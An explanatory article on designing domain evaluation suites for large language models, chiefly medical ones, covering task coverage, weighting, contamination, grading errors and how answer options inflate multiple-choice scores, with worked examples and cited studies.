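# How to build a domain evaluation suite for large language models whose scores are neither inflated nor deflated

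## What is a domain evaluation suite, and what makes its score too high or too low?

A domain evaluation suite is a collection of tests, with scoring rules, for judging how well a large language model does the work of one field, such as medicine or law. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers quote test scores when they release a model, and a hospital or law firm may consult them before buying one. Researchers usually call a single published test a benchmark, and they write more of them every year. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, counted 736 papers that introduced or updated a healthcare or biomedical test in the first eight months of 2026, up from 174 in the same months of 2024.

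A suite's score is useful only if it is close to the model's real performance in the field. The score can be too high (inflated), for instance because the model saw the questions in training, or too low (deflated), for instance because the reference answers are wrong.

### Items, answer keys and rubrics

The unit of a suite is the item: one question or task. In a multiple-choice item the model gets a question and a few options, one of them right and the others (the distractors) wrong. The builder records the right option in an answer key, and a few lines of code compare the model's choice with the key. An invented example:

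> A 58-year-old man wakes with a red, swollen and very painful big toe. Fluid from the joint contains needle-shaped, negatively birefringent crystals. What is the diagnosis? (A) pseudogout (B) gout (C) rheumatoid arthritis (D) psoriatic arthritis

The correct answer is B. A model that guesses at random gets the item right one time in four, and a model with partial knowledge of the subject can work backwards from the options.

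The builder can also present the same patient as a free-text item, with no options and the question "What is the diagnosis, and how would you treat it?" Many different answers would be acceptable, so the builder writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points. It might give 4 points for naming gout, 3 for offering an anti-inflammatory drug and 3 for checking the man's kidney function before choosing one. Either a physician or a model grader (a second language model that scores the first one's answers) then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The model grader is far cheaper. "Gout; take ibuprofen" earns full credit in the multiple-choice version but only 7 points out of 10 here, because it leaves out the kidney check, which matters most if the man has kidney disease.

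Published rubrics can be just as short. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), a set of 32 real and deliberately hard patient cases, gives accuracy a weight of 0.40, clinical reasoning 0.30, and thoroughness and clinical relevance 0.15 each. Short-answer items, such as a drug dose or a disease code, fall between the two formats. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) describes them as easier to check than open-ended answers, though the model has no list to choose from.

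Some tasks take more than one reply. To diagnose a patient, for example, a model receives the complaint, decides what to ask and which tests to order, reads the results in a records system and commits to a diagnosis. A system that chooses its own steps and uses tools such as a database or a browser is called an agent. Wang found that the share of new test papers aimed at agents rose from 9.0% in January to August 2024 to 28.3% in the same months of 2026. A model that does well on written questions may not do well on such tasks. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) notes that scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, did not predict scores on AgentClinic-MedQA, where the model holds a conversation of several turns and calls tools.

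### A score is an estimate

A score is only evidence of an ability, though people often read it as the ability itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that nobody outside research cares how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark, only whether it can do mathematics. People outside research care about the target domain, which is the real tasks of the field in their real proportions.

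*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage tends to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that population. Even generalized accuracy can differ from performance in the target domain, since questions similar to those in a licensing exam are still exam questions.

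To see where the distance comes from, divide the field's work into types of task and number them *k*. Let *w<sub>k</sub>* be the share of real work that type *k* makes up, and *p<sub>k</sub>* the model's real success rate on it. Then

real performance = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *p<sub>k</sub>*

Let *v<sub>k</sub>* be the share of the suite's items that belong to type *k*, and *q<sub>k</sub>* the rate at which the scoring credits the model with success on them. Then

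reported score = Σ *v<sub>k</sub>* *q<sub>k</sub>* + sampling noise

Subtracting one from the other splits the error into separate parts:

score − real performance = Σ (*v<sub>k</sub>* − *w<sub>k</sub>*) *p<sub>k</sub>* + Σ *v<sub>k</sub>* (*q<sub>k</sub>* − *p<sub>k</sub>*) + sampling noise

The term with *v* − *w* is the coverage error, which arises when the suite mixes tasks in different proportions than the field does. To measure it, a builder first needs a list of the field's tasks, like the one behind the medical suite MedHELM. If the suite has items of every type and the builder publishes results for each type, a reader can correct this error by weighting the results by each type's real share of the field's tasks. Huang (2026) does this with public results in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, and notes that reweighting can't help where a type has no items,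 so the claim has to be limited to the types that have them.

Types can also be levels of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard each item was in 25 popular benchmarks and compared the results with an even spread from easy to hard. In 10 of the benchmarks, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to match the even spread. An even spread is only a default for when nobody knows the real mix, so this does not prove that those ten misrepresent any particular field. The paper's result about gaps depends less on the choice of an even spread. If a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a model can improve a great deal within that range and the score may not change, however many times the tester repeats the run.

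The term with *q* − *p* is the measurement error. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data or in sources it can look up, pushes *q* above *p*. So do multiple-choice options that give the answer away and a lenient grader. Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and a grader that rejects good answers usually push *q* below *p*. The test setup (the prompt, tools, token limit, reasoning effort and the code that reads the answer) can push *q* either way. For example, a tight token limit cuts answers short, while open internet access may let the model find the answer key.

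These effects can be large. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) expanded a set of exam questions and changed their structure to remove cues peculiar to multiple choice. The best model they tested lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The tested models scored higher on items that were already online and lower on items with several writing errors. The evidence on contamination is weaker than the evidence on writing errors, because the best automatic check for online copies agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

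The remaining error is sampling noise, meaning that another draw of items or another run would give a slightly different total. Huang's analysis suggests that this noise is often too large to ignore, with 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten systems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified too close to rank. Adding items reduces sampling noise but not errors of coverage or measurement. For example, a suite of 50,000 exam questions measures performance on exam questions very precisely, but not performance on the domain's other tasks.

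### Why a plausible total proves nothing

Suppose a clinic's work consists of two types of task, and a suite measures a model on both.

| Type of task | Share of real work (*w*) | Real success (*p*) | Share of suite (*v*) | Credited success (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 20% | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Treatment plan for one patient | 80% | 60% | 20% | 30% |

Real performance is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%, and the reported score is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 30 = 66%. The two match only because the errors happen to cancel. Too many easy factual questions add 18 points, wrong answer keys on those questions subtract 12, and a harsh grader who fails half of the good treatment plans subtracts the other 6.

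The score becomes misleading when the suite or the model changes. If the builder corrects the keys, the score rises to 78%, which is further from the truth than before. Suppose instead that the old keys and the harsh grader stay in place, and a new model gets 80% of treatment plans right. Real performance rises by 16 points, to 82%, but the score rises only from 66% to 68%. A buyer would conclude that the new model is hardly worth the money.

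Something similar happens in real data. Sharma and colleagues gave seven AI systems six patient scenarios twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The systems passed 8 of the 42 cases in multiple choice and 12 in free text, a modest difference in totals. However, 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format, with 10 cases passed only in free text and 6 only in multiple choice. Each system seems to have answered each version once, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of those changes, but the totals don't show them whatever the cause.

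### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They call what a test is supposed to measure the construct, and they use the term construct validity for the degree to which the scores support claims about it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two threats to construct validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which corresponds to the coverage error. Its scores may also depend on things unrelated to the construct, which corresponds to the measurement error. Messick explains that, under this second threat, irrelevant difficulty makes scores "invalidly low", and irrelevant easiness, including material that the test-taker already knows, makes them "invalidly high".

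What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If a model gives the right dose in the wrong data format, the error doesn't show a lack of medical knowledge. But if the hospital's software accepts only that format, the error belongs in a score meant to show whether the model can be used there. Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted, and the same suite can be valid for one claim and poor for another.

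The broadest evidence on how well published benchmarks handle this comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model reduced them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

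Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they measure, although the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should appears in 53.4%. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of these papers a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is real or due to chance. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks.

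The review's best-known figure, that 38% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, is probably too low. The results section gives 38.2% for exams and other pre-existing sources, and a separate 42.6% for data from existing benchmarks. A paper can use both, so at least 42.6% must reuse something. Reuse matters because old questions are more likely to be in the training data, and because the new benchmark inherits the old one's mix of questions and its mistakes.

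These percentages are rough. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, with moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies release themselves and papers in specialist journals, where a medical or legal suite may well appear. Model graders have also become more common since the review, in which 17.1% of benchmarks used one. In Wang's wider collection, which a language model classified, the share rose from 25.8% in early 2024 to 40.3% in 2026. Grading errors probably matter more now than the review suggests.

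Bean and colleagues turned the gaps into an eight-part checklist: defining what is measured, measuring only that, choosing items that represent the whole task, acknowledging the limits of reused data, preparing for contamination, comparing models with statistics, analysing models' errors, and justifying the validity of the result. They tried it on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K does well on several counts, since its builders wrote the problems from scratch and stated their purpose. But it has no private set of held-back problems, and models did markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which is a likely sign of contamination. The reviewers accept GSM8K as a test of school mathematics but are more doubtful when people cite it as a test of logical reasoning.

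### What to ask of a suite

A reader can learn a lot about an unfamiliar score by asking a few questions. Several of these questions draw on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside testers.

- Which real tasks does the score speak for, and in what proportions? The builder should publish results by type of task and name the types that the suite leaves out.
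- Could the model have seen the items? Private questions are the better answer. For public ones, ask when they first appeared and whether the model had internet access during the test.
- Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it? It need not have been a person: GPT-4 extracted the patient data behind the 11,100 labelled items of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical risk calculators, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025).
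- If a model did the grading, how often did it agree with human experts on a representative sample of answers? Agreement among several model graders is weaker evidence, because they can share a mistake.
- Did the setup give the model a fair chance? The report should state the prompt, the reasoning effort and the company that served the model, since the same model can perform differently from one provider to another. The testers should have tuned their prompts on other items than the ones they report.
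- How wide is the margin of error, and does it cover only these items or the wider population of similar ones?

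## Which tasks should the suite cover, and in what proportions?

To keep the coverage error small, a builder can list the field's tasks with people who do them, group the tasks, estimate how often each group occurs and how much harm its errors do, collect items for each group, and record any groups that have no items. The two medical projects that supply most of the evidence here listed and grouped tasks carefully, but both gave every benchmark the same weight, regardless of how much of the real work its tasks make up.

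### Listing the tasks

To build MedHELM, a suite from Stanford University and Microsoft, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) began with the tasks in a review in the medical journal *JAMA* of how researchers had tested language models in health care. With a clinician's help, they regrouped these by purpose into a draft of 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories. For example, the category "Clinical Decision Support" contains the subcategory "Planning Treatments", which contains the task of checking drug interactions.

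Twenty-nine practising clinicians from 14 specialties then reviewed the draft in a survey. They first assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their choices matched the builders'. They also rated how fully the list covered routine medical work, giving it an average of 4.21 out of 5, and wrote 107 comments. Bedi and colleagues revised the list in response, and the final version has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

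The 96.7% shows that the categories are clear, though the sorting was easy, such as putting "Scheduling Resources and Staff" under "Administration and Workflow". It doesn't show that the list is complete. The rating of 4.21 is some evidence of completeness, but it applies to the draft, and the panel was narrow. Twenty-six of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford, nine were in internal medicine, and none was in obstetrics. All of them gave a medical specialty, although the taxonomy assigns much of the work to nurses, schedulers and billing specialists. A builder who copies this method should recruit from every group that does the work, and from more than one institution.

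A task list drawn from earlier tests of language models misses what those tests missed, and according to the same *JAMA* review, about 64% of them dealt only with licensing exams and diagnosis. The clinicians' comments led to 23 more tasks, so the draft did have gaps.

An alternative is to start from a list made for another purpose. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's suite of tasks from across the economy, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, and uses the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics records for each occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into tasks, which cover most of the recorded activities. A government inventory can't be biased towards what language models do well, because its compilers had no models in mind. However, it describes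 American jobs, and choosing sectors by economic output favours expensive work over common work. The openly released part of the suite is also far too small to judge a model on any one job, such as accounting, because its 220 tasks average five per occupation.

### Setting the proportions

Suppose a clinic wants a model for three tasks. The model answers 90% of factual questions correctly, writes 70% of referral letters acceptably and gets 50% of treatment plans right. The table shows the overall score each mix of items would produce if every item were graded without error.

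| Type of task | Model's success | Real share of work | Suite with only factual questions | Suite heavy in treatment plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 90% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Referral letter | 70% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment plan | 50% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| **Total** | | **64%** | **90%** | **58%** |

The true figure is 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 64%. The suite of factual questions inflates the score by 26 points, and the suite heavy in treatment plans deflates it by 6.

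Wrong proportions can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a competing model scores 75% on factual questions, 70% on letters and 60% on treatment plans. Its overall score for this clinic's mix of tasks is 66%, slightly better than the first model's, but it scores 15 points lower on the suite of factual questions.

The builder doesn't need exact shares. Moving some share of the suite from one type of task to another changes the total score by that share times the difference between the model's scores on the two types. If the model scores 90 on factual questions and 50 on treatment plans, and the clinic overestimates the share of factual questions by 10 percentage points at the expense of treatment plans, the total rises by 0.1 × (90 − 50) = 4 points. If the model did equally well on both, the mistake would not change the total. It therefore makes sense to run a rough version of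 the suite first, then work most on estimating the shares of the tasks whose scores differ most.

Published scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. *InclusionMed* (2026) combines five medical benchmarks into an index, each with a weight of 20%. Four test work by clinicians and medical researchers, and one tests administrative work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fourth of 22 models, with 52.4 on the four clinical and research benchmarks and 16.0 on the administrative one. xAI's Grok 4.7 came seventh, with 47.4 and 24.9. If the two kinds of work counted equally, Grok 4.7 would rank above GPT-6 Astra. Neither weighting is right for every user. A hospital that wants help with insurance paperwork should give administrative work more weight than one that wants help with diagnosis.

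A hospital can estimate the shares by counting orders, letters and messages in its records system, or by asking staff to log their tasks for a week. If it already uses a chatbot, the log of questions is better evidence, because the mix of tasks staff give a chatbot differs from the mix in their work overall. The builder also has to decide whether to weight tasks by number or by hours. A treatment plan may take as long as 20 refill requests, so a suite meant to estimate time saved should weight by hours.

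Task frequency alone is a poor guide to proportions when some errors are much worse than others. If 10 of every 1,000 patient messages describe an emergency and the suite uses the same proportions, a model that handles 95% of ordinary messages and half of the emergencies correctly scores 94.6%. A model that handles 94% of ordinary messages and every emergency correctly scores only 94.1%, although it is safer.

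The builder could multiply each weight by the severity of an error, but the result would no longer be a success rate, and readers would disagree about severity. It is clearer to publish the frequency-weighted total and separate scores for the tasks where failure does serious harm. These separate scores can differ greatly between models that otherwise score similarly. On HealthBench Professional, one of the five benchmarks in the index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on medical understanding tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7. On safety and ethics tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5.

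Rare tasks where mistakes have serious consequences also need more items than their share would give them. A suite of 500 patient messages in the real proportions would contain only five emergencies. A builder can instead collect, say, 100 emergencies and 400 ordinary messages, score the two groups separately, and give the emergencies a weight of 1% in the total. The extra emergencies make that group's score more precise, and the weighting keeps the total in line with the real proportions.

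### Filling the groups and recording the gaps

Once the list exists, the builder matches items to it. Bedi and colleagues assembled 35 benchmarks, of which 17 already existed. They made five more from medical datasets that nobody had used to test language models, and built 13 from scratch, mostly from real patient records. Ten of the benchmarks cover clinical decision support, eight cover patient communication, six cover note writing, six cover research, and five cover administration.

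Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, which Bedi and colleagues describe as complete coverage, but some of the 121 tasks have none. Fifteen subcategories have only one benchmark, and the five administrative benchmarks are narrower than their category's name suggests. Three concern referrals, to a hospice, a clinic and ear, nose and throat specialists. The other two cover assigning billing codes and answering questions from earlier notes. No benchmark tests rostering staff, managing inventory or estimating what a patient will have to pay, though all three are on the task list.

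This affects how to read the suite's best-known result. Nine models, all since superseded, scored 0.76 to 0.89 on patient communication, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes. They scored 0.65 to 0.75 on research, 0.61 to 0.76 on decision support and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. The low administration scores cover only referrals, billing codes and document checks.

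Scoring also differs between categories. Three model graders scored the 13 free-text benchmarks from 1 to 5, and their scores agreed with clinicians' scores about as well as clinicians' scores agreed with each other. Judging by their descriptions, 11 of those 13 are in patient communication and note writing, while all five administrative benchmarks have fixed answers. This means a mediocre letter earns partial credit but a wrong referral decision earns none. Some of the gap between the categories may therefore come from the scoring, so comparing models within a category is safer than comparing categories.

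An overall score also gives each type of task an implicit weight. MedHELM's average weights every benchmark equally, so decision support, with 10 of the 35 benchmarks, makes up 29% of the score, and administration makes up 14%. These shares depend on how many datasets the team could find or build.

*InclusionMed* shows the gaps more openly. Its map has nine cells, combining three groups of users (patients and the public, healthcare professionals, administrators) with three abilities (knowledge, reasoning, and agency, the ability to carry out actions). The collaboration started from 388 candidate benchmarks and checked their relevance, sources, availability and overlap, among other things. Eight passed, and the team ran the same eight models on each of them. The five benchmarks in the index fill three cells and leave knowledge and help for patients untested.

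Some of that emptiness was deliberate. The team dropped three knowledge benchmarks because the three best models all scored at least 85, and it dropped the original HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because the eight models' scores were too close together. This makes sense for ranking models, since a test that every strong model passes can't separate them. But a hospital also wants to know what the models already do well. Removing those tasks lowers the total, which is part of the reason the index's top score is 49.1. A builder can avoid this problem by dropping such a test from the ranking but still counting its score, at its real weight, in the estimate of performance.

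The map can also make a cell look covered when it holds very few tasks. Of the 1,034 tasks in the five benchmarks, 386 concern assessment and diagnosis, and only seven concern follow-up and monitoring, which is a large part of caring for any chronic disease. At most six of those seven are in HealthBench Professional, where the ten best models' scores for follow-up ranged from 29.0 to 85.2. With so few tasks, one or two answers could account for much of the difference. It is better to treat a cell like this as empty.

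Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* that adding more items of the same kind doesn't fill a gap in a suite. Their method, Comp-Comp, finds gaps automatically. A program converts every passage of the field's reference texts, and every question in the suite, into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then estimates how densely the passages and the questions fill each region. Where there are many passages and few questions, the builder generates new questions. The program also compares each new batch of reference text with the text already collected, and adds it only if the overlap is small.

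Chen and colleagues used this to build a benchmark of 24,883 questions about a university's staff, courses and departments. Their tests suggest that many of the questions in a typical benchmark are redundant. Llama 3 8B scored 0.374 on a set of 24,591 questions and 0.376 on 1,189 questions they selected for coverage.

Their results on medical questions are less convincing. They cut MedQA, a set of licensing-style questions, from 1,273 items to 28, and a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 0.684 to 0.786. A higher score doesn't make a test more accurate, although they present the rise as a sign that the smaller set is as good or better. With 28 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the original score is within it.

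Using Comp-Comp to set proportions also causes a problem, because it spreads questions evenly over the topics in the reference texts. A rare disease with a long textbook chapter may get as many questions as high blood pressure. Comp-Comp also groups texts by meaning, so a question about a drug's usual dose can be close to one about whether a particular patient should stop taking it, although the second is a different and harder task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best where the field's knowledge is limited and stable. It is useful for finding topics that a suite has missed, but the builder still needs other evidence for the weights. Their procedure supplies some, because they also added questions that people had asked in forums and lists of frequent questions.

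### Language and local practice

A suite can cover every type of task but only in one language or country. In the InclusionMed collection, 88% of the 388 candidate benchmarks include English. If each benchmark is counted once per language, English makes up 65% of the total, Chinese 13% and Spanish 3%. The first-listed institution was American for 37% of the benchmarks and Chinese for 32%.

The five benchmarks in the index are even more concentrated. English accounts for 93% of their tasks, followed by Portuguese with 29 tasks and Estonian with 21. The team could identify a country for only 338 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. A high score on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model would work well in Tallinn or Nairobi.

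Translating an American suite would fix only part of this. The administrative benchmark has 75 American cases, a third of which are about getting an insurer's approval before treatment. In a country where the state pays hospitals directly, that task may hardly exist, and other paperwork takes its place. Medical answers also vary, because countries differ in which drugs are available, which antibiotics still work against local infections and which guidelines doctors must follow. An American answer key can therefore mark a locally correct answer wrong, and give a model that has learned American practice credit for advice that a local doctor would reject.

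Rubrics could reward a model for adapting to local context or resources, but only 27 of the 2,331 scoring criteria in the five benchmarks, about 1%, deal with this. A builder outside the United States should have local practitioners go through the task list, delete what doesn't apply, add what is missing and write new answer keys. If some items come from a published suite, the builder should report results on them separately from results on local items. A builder who can't adapt the suite this way should name the country and language for which the score holds.

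### Selecting hard items

Builders often prefer difficult items, because easy ones no longer distinguish good models. OpenAI did so in HealthBench Professional, which it published in April 2026. The benchmark contains 525 conversations in which a clinician asks a chatbot for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal share. About a third of the items come from red teaming, in which physicians tried to find weaknesses in the models.

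GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when run in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, and 48.1 without it. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Among other companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.20 36.1.

The selection achieved its purpose, since the InclusionMed team kept this benchmark after dropping the original HealthBench for failing to separate models. But a score of 59.0 doesn't mean that 41% of ordinary answers are bad. The rubrics give partial credit, OpenAI subtracts points for long answers, and the items are much harder than a clinician's usual questions. Before launch, OpenAI also had doctors test the product on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and The Decoder reports that the doctors rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. That figure comes from the company and uses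 a looser standard than a detailed rubric. Still, the gap between 59.0 and 99.6 shows how much the choice of items and standard can affect a single product's score.

Scores broken down by item type allow a rough estimate of the effect of oversampling. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report such scores for a medical system that their company, TietAI, sells. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, one version scored 76.4 on the 256 items labelled typical and 56.1 on the 269 labelled difficult, or 66.0 overall. If the difficult items are the ones that OpenAI oversampled, dividing their number by 3.5 leaves about 77, or 23% of the new total, and raises the overall score to about 72 (0.77 × 76.4 + 0.23 × 56.1).

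So the oversampling alone lowered this system's score by around 6 points. Even the score of 72 does not estimate performance in ordinary use, because many red-teaming items remain in the mix and physicians produced the conversations for a test. The product beat physicians by 15 points on a set full of hard and adversarial questions, but the gap on routine questions could be quite different.

Selecting hard items can also favour one company's models over another's if the builder uses one model's failures to decide what is hard. Suppose two models each fail 30% of ordinary items, but their failures are unrelated. The builder oversamples the items that model A fails until they make up 60% of the suite. Model A now scores 40% and model B still scores 70%, although they are equally good. If both models failed the same items, both would score 40%. Real models share some weaknesses, so the actual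 bias lies between these two cases.

If the physicians were attacking OpenAI's models, this mechanism would handicap OpenAI. A company could also benefit from its own benchmark, because it knows best what its rubrics reward and may train on similar data. In this case, OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, also does the grading. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose company competes with OpenAI, argue that outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI published only total scores for the models it compared. They ask for the individual answers, model settings and margins of error.

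Later results don't settle it either. In the InclusionMed tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the top two places in all six named specialties of HealthBench Professional. On PhysicianBench, where a model has to look up patients and enter orders in a simulated records system, they completed 46% and 40% of the cases, against 62% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 59% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's models may be better at answering clinicians' questions than at operating software, but the same pattern would appear if HealthBench Professional favoured them. Any handicap from selecting items that were hard for GPT-5.4 would also have faded by now, since those items aren't necessarily hard for its successors.

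A builder can avoid most of this doubt by having physicians rate each item's difficulty before any model answers it, or by counting an item as hard only when models from several companies fail it. The suite should also include a random sample of ordinary tasks, scored separately from the hard ones. The hard items then show which model is stronger, and the random sample shows how often each model succeeds in normal use.

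## How does the format of the questions change the score?

After choosing the tasks, a builder has to decide whether to make the questions multiple choice. Twelve models averaged 82.3% on a set of medical exam questions with answer options and 50.9% on the same questions without them. Some of the drop probably came from losing the help of the options, and some may have come from good free-text answers being marked wrong.

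### How options help

The earlier item about the man with needle-shaped crystals in his toe joint gave pseudogout, gout, rheumatoid arthritis and psoriatic arthritis as options. A model that couldn't name the disease without those options can still get the item right in several ways.

- **Elimination.** If the model knows only that the two kinds of arthritis don't produce crystals, it can rule them out and guess between the other two.
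- **Recognition.** The word "gout" may be enough to bring back a link with needle-shaped crystals that the model would not have found by itself.
- **Inferring the question.** Test writers tend to put the right answer next to its closest look-alike. The pair "gout" and "pseudogout" suggests that the question is about crystals and that one of the two is correct, even to a model that never sees the question.

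Lasik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger that tested the last of these directly by showing language models only the options. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 points. Memorisation can produce the same result, since a model may recognise the options if the item was in its training data.

Blind guessing adds less than all this. If a model can answer a share *s* of the questions unaided and guesses among *m* options on the rest, its expected score is

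*s* + (1 − *s*) / *m*

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% on average. If it could always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it would average 75%.

### The same questions without options

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the source of the opening figures, used 2,576 questions from three public sets: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and MedBullets (practice cases for the US licensing exam). Twelve models from six providers answered each question twice, once with the options and once without. A model grader compared the free-text answers with the answer key.

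Every model scored roughly 24 to 40 points lower in free text than in multiple choice, a gap too large for blind guessing to explain. The models averaged 50.9% in free text and 82.3% in multiple choice. If they had guessed among the four options on every question they missed in free text, their average would have risen only to about 63%. Ruling out two options every time before guessing would have raised it to about 75%. To reach 82.3%, they had to correctly answer 64% of the questions they had missed.

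Smaller models gained more from having answer options. The larger model from each provider led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without them, and the gap was wider without them in all six pairs.

| Models | With options | Without options | Points gained from options | Share of free-text misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six smaller models | 77% | 44% | 33 | 59% |
| Six larger models | 87% | 58% | 30 | 70% |

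The larger models made better use of the options, recovering 70% of their misses, but the smaller models gained more points because they had more misses to recover. A hospital that wants a small model it can run on its own computers would therefore underestimate how much it gives up if it looked only at multiple-choice scores.

MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, Google's models for medicine, lost the most, falling by 40.0 and 37.6 points. With options, MedGemma 27B scored higher than two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Without options, it scored lower than both. The paper's costs per correct answer imply that it got about 49% correct, against roughly 54% for Llama 4 Maverick and 57% for Mistral Large 3. A buyer choosing among these three would pick a different model depending on the format.

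Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the answer options. Two models from one family are weak evidence for that, and even those two don't show the pattern consistently. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, close to the average loss, and two small general models lost the most.

### Changing the structure of the options

Lasik and colleagues kept some form of choice in most of their questions but changed its structure. Their 38,431 five-option questions came from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and some were also in English. The team used text patterns to find questions suited to one of four alterations, which together covered 68% of the set.

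| Alteration | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple statements | Lists numbered statements and offers combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" | The model must list exactly the true statements |
| Multiple answers | Includes an option such as "C and D are correct" | The combined option disappears, and the model must pick every correct option |
| Answer substitution | Has one correct option | "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option |
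| Open-ended | Makes sense without its options | The model writes its own answer, and a model grader judges it |

Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the 21 models, lost 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish, averaged over the first three alterations. Across both languages, its accuracy fell from 77.3% on the original questions to 47.0% on the altered ones. It scored 63.1% on the open-ended questions, but these were different questions, so the figures don't show that writing an answer is easier than choosing one.

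MedGemma 27B again did badly, and its 52-point fall in English was the largest of any model. But the seven medical models lost, on average, about as much as the general models in English (36 points against 38) and less in Polish (24 against 37). These averages are hard to compare because weak models have fewer points to lose, but they don't support the idea that medical training in general makes a model depend on answer options.

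One medical model, MediPhi-Instruct, improved on the altered Polish questions by 3.8 points on average and had the highest altered score among the medical models. All of the gain came from questions with substituted answers, where its accuracy rose from 30–42% to 58–61% across the five Polish exams. On the same kind of question in English, its accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on the medical exam and from 43% to 16% on the dental exam. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the model tended to choose "None of the answers is correct", at least in Polish.

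The alteration rewards that habit because "None of the answers is correct" is the right answer to every altered item, so a program that always chose it would score 100% without reading the question. To test whether a model notices that no option fits, a builder should also add the "none" option to many items whose correct answer is still listed, and report accuracy on the two kinds of item separately.

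### Why some of the fall may be deflation

The altered questions have faults too, most of which reduce the score, so the lower score may understate the model's true ability.

**Some questions need their options.** Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 questions when they removed the options. One MedMCQA item reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and the options supply the statements. Without them, a dentist could write a true statement about that tooth that doesn't match the answer key. Nobody has published a count of such items in the set. If they made up 10% of it, and models got 80% of them right with options and almost none without, these items would explain about 8 of the 31 points.

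For the open-ended version, Lasik and colleagues chose only questions that should be answerable from the text alone. Even so, medical experts who reviewed a sample of the answers set aside 167 of 1,200 judgements because the question was unclear, outdated or otherwise invalid.

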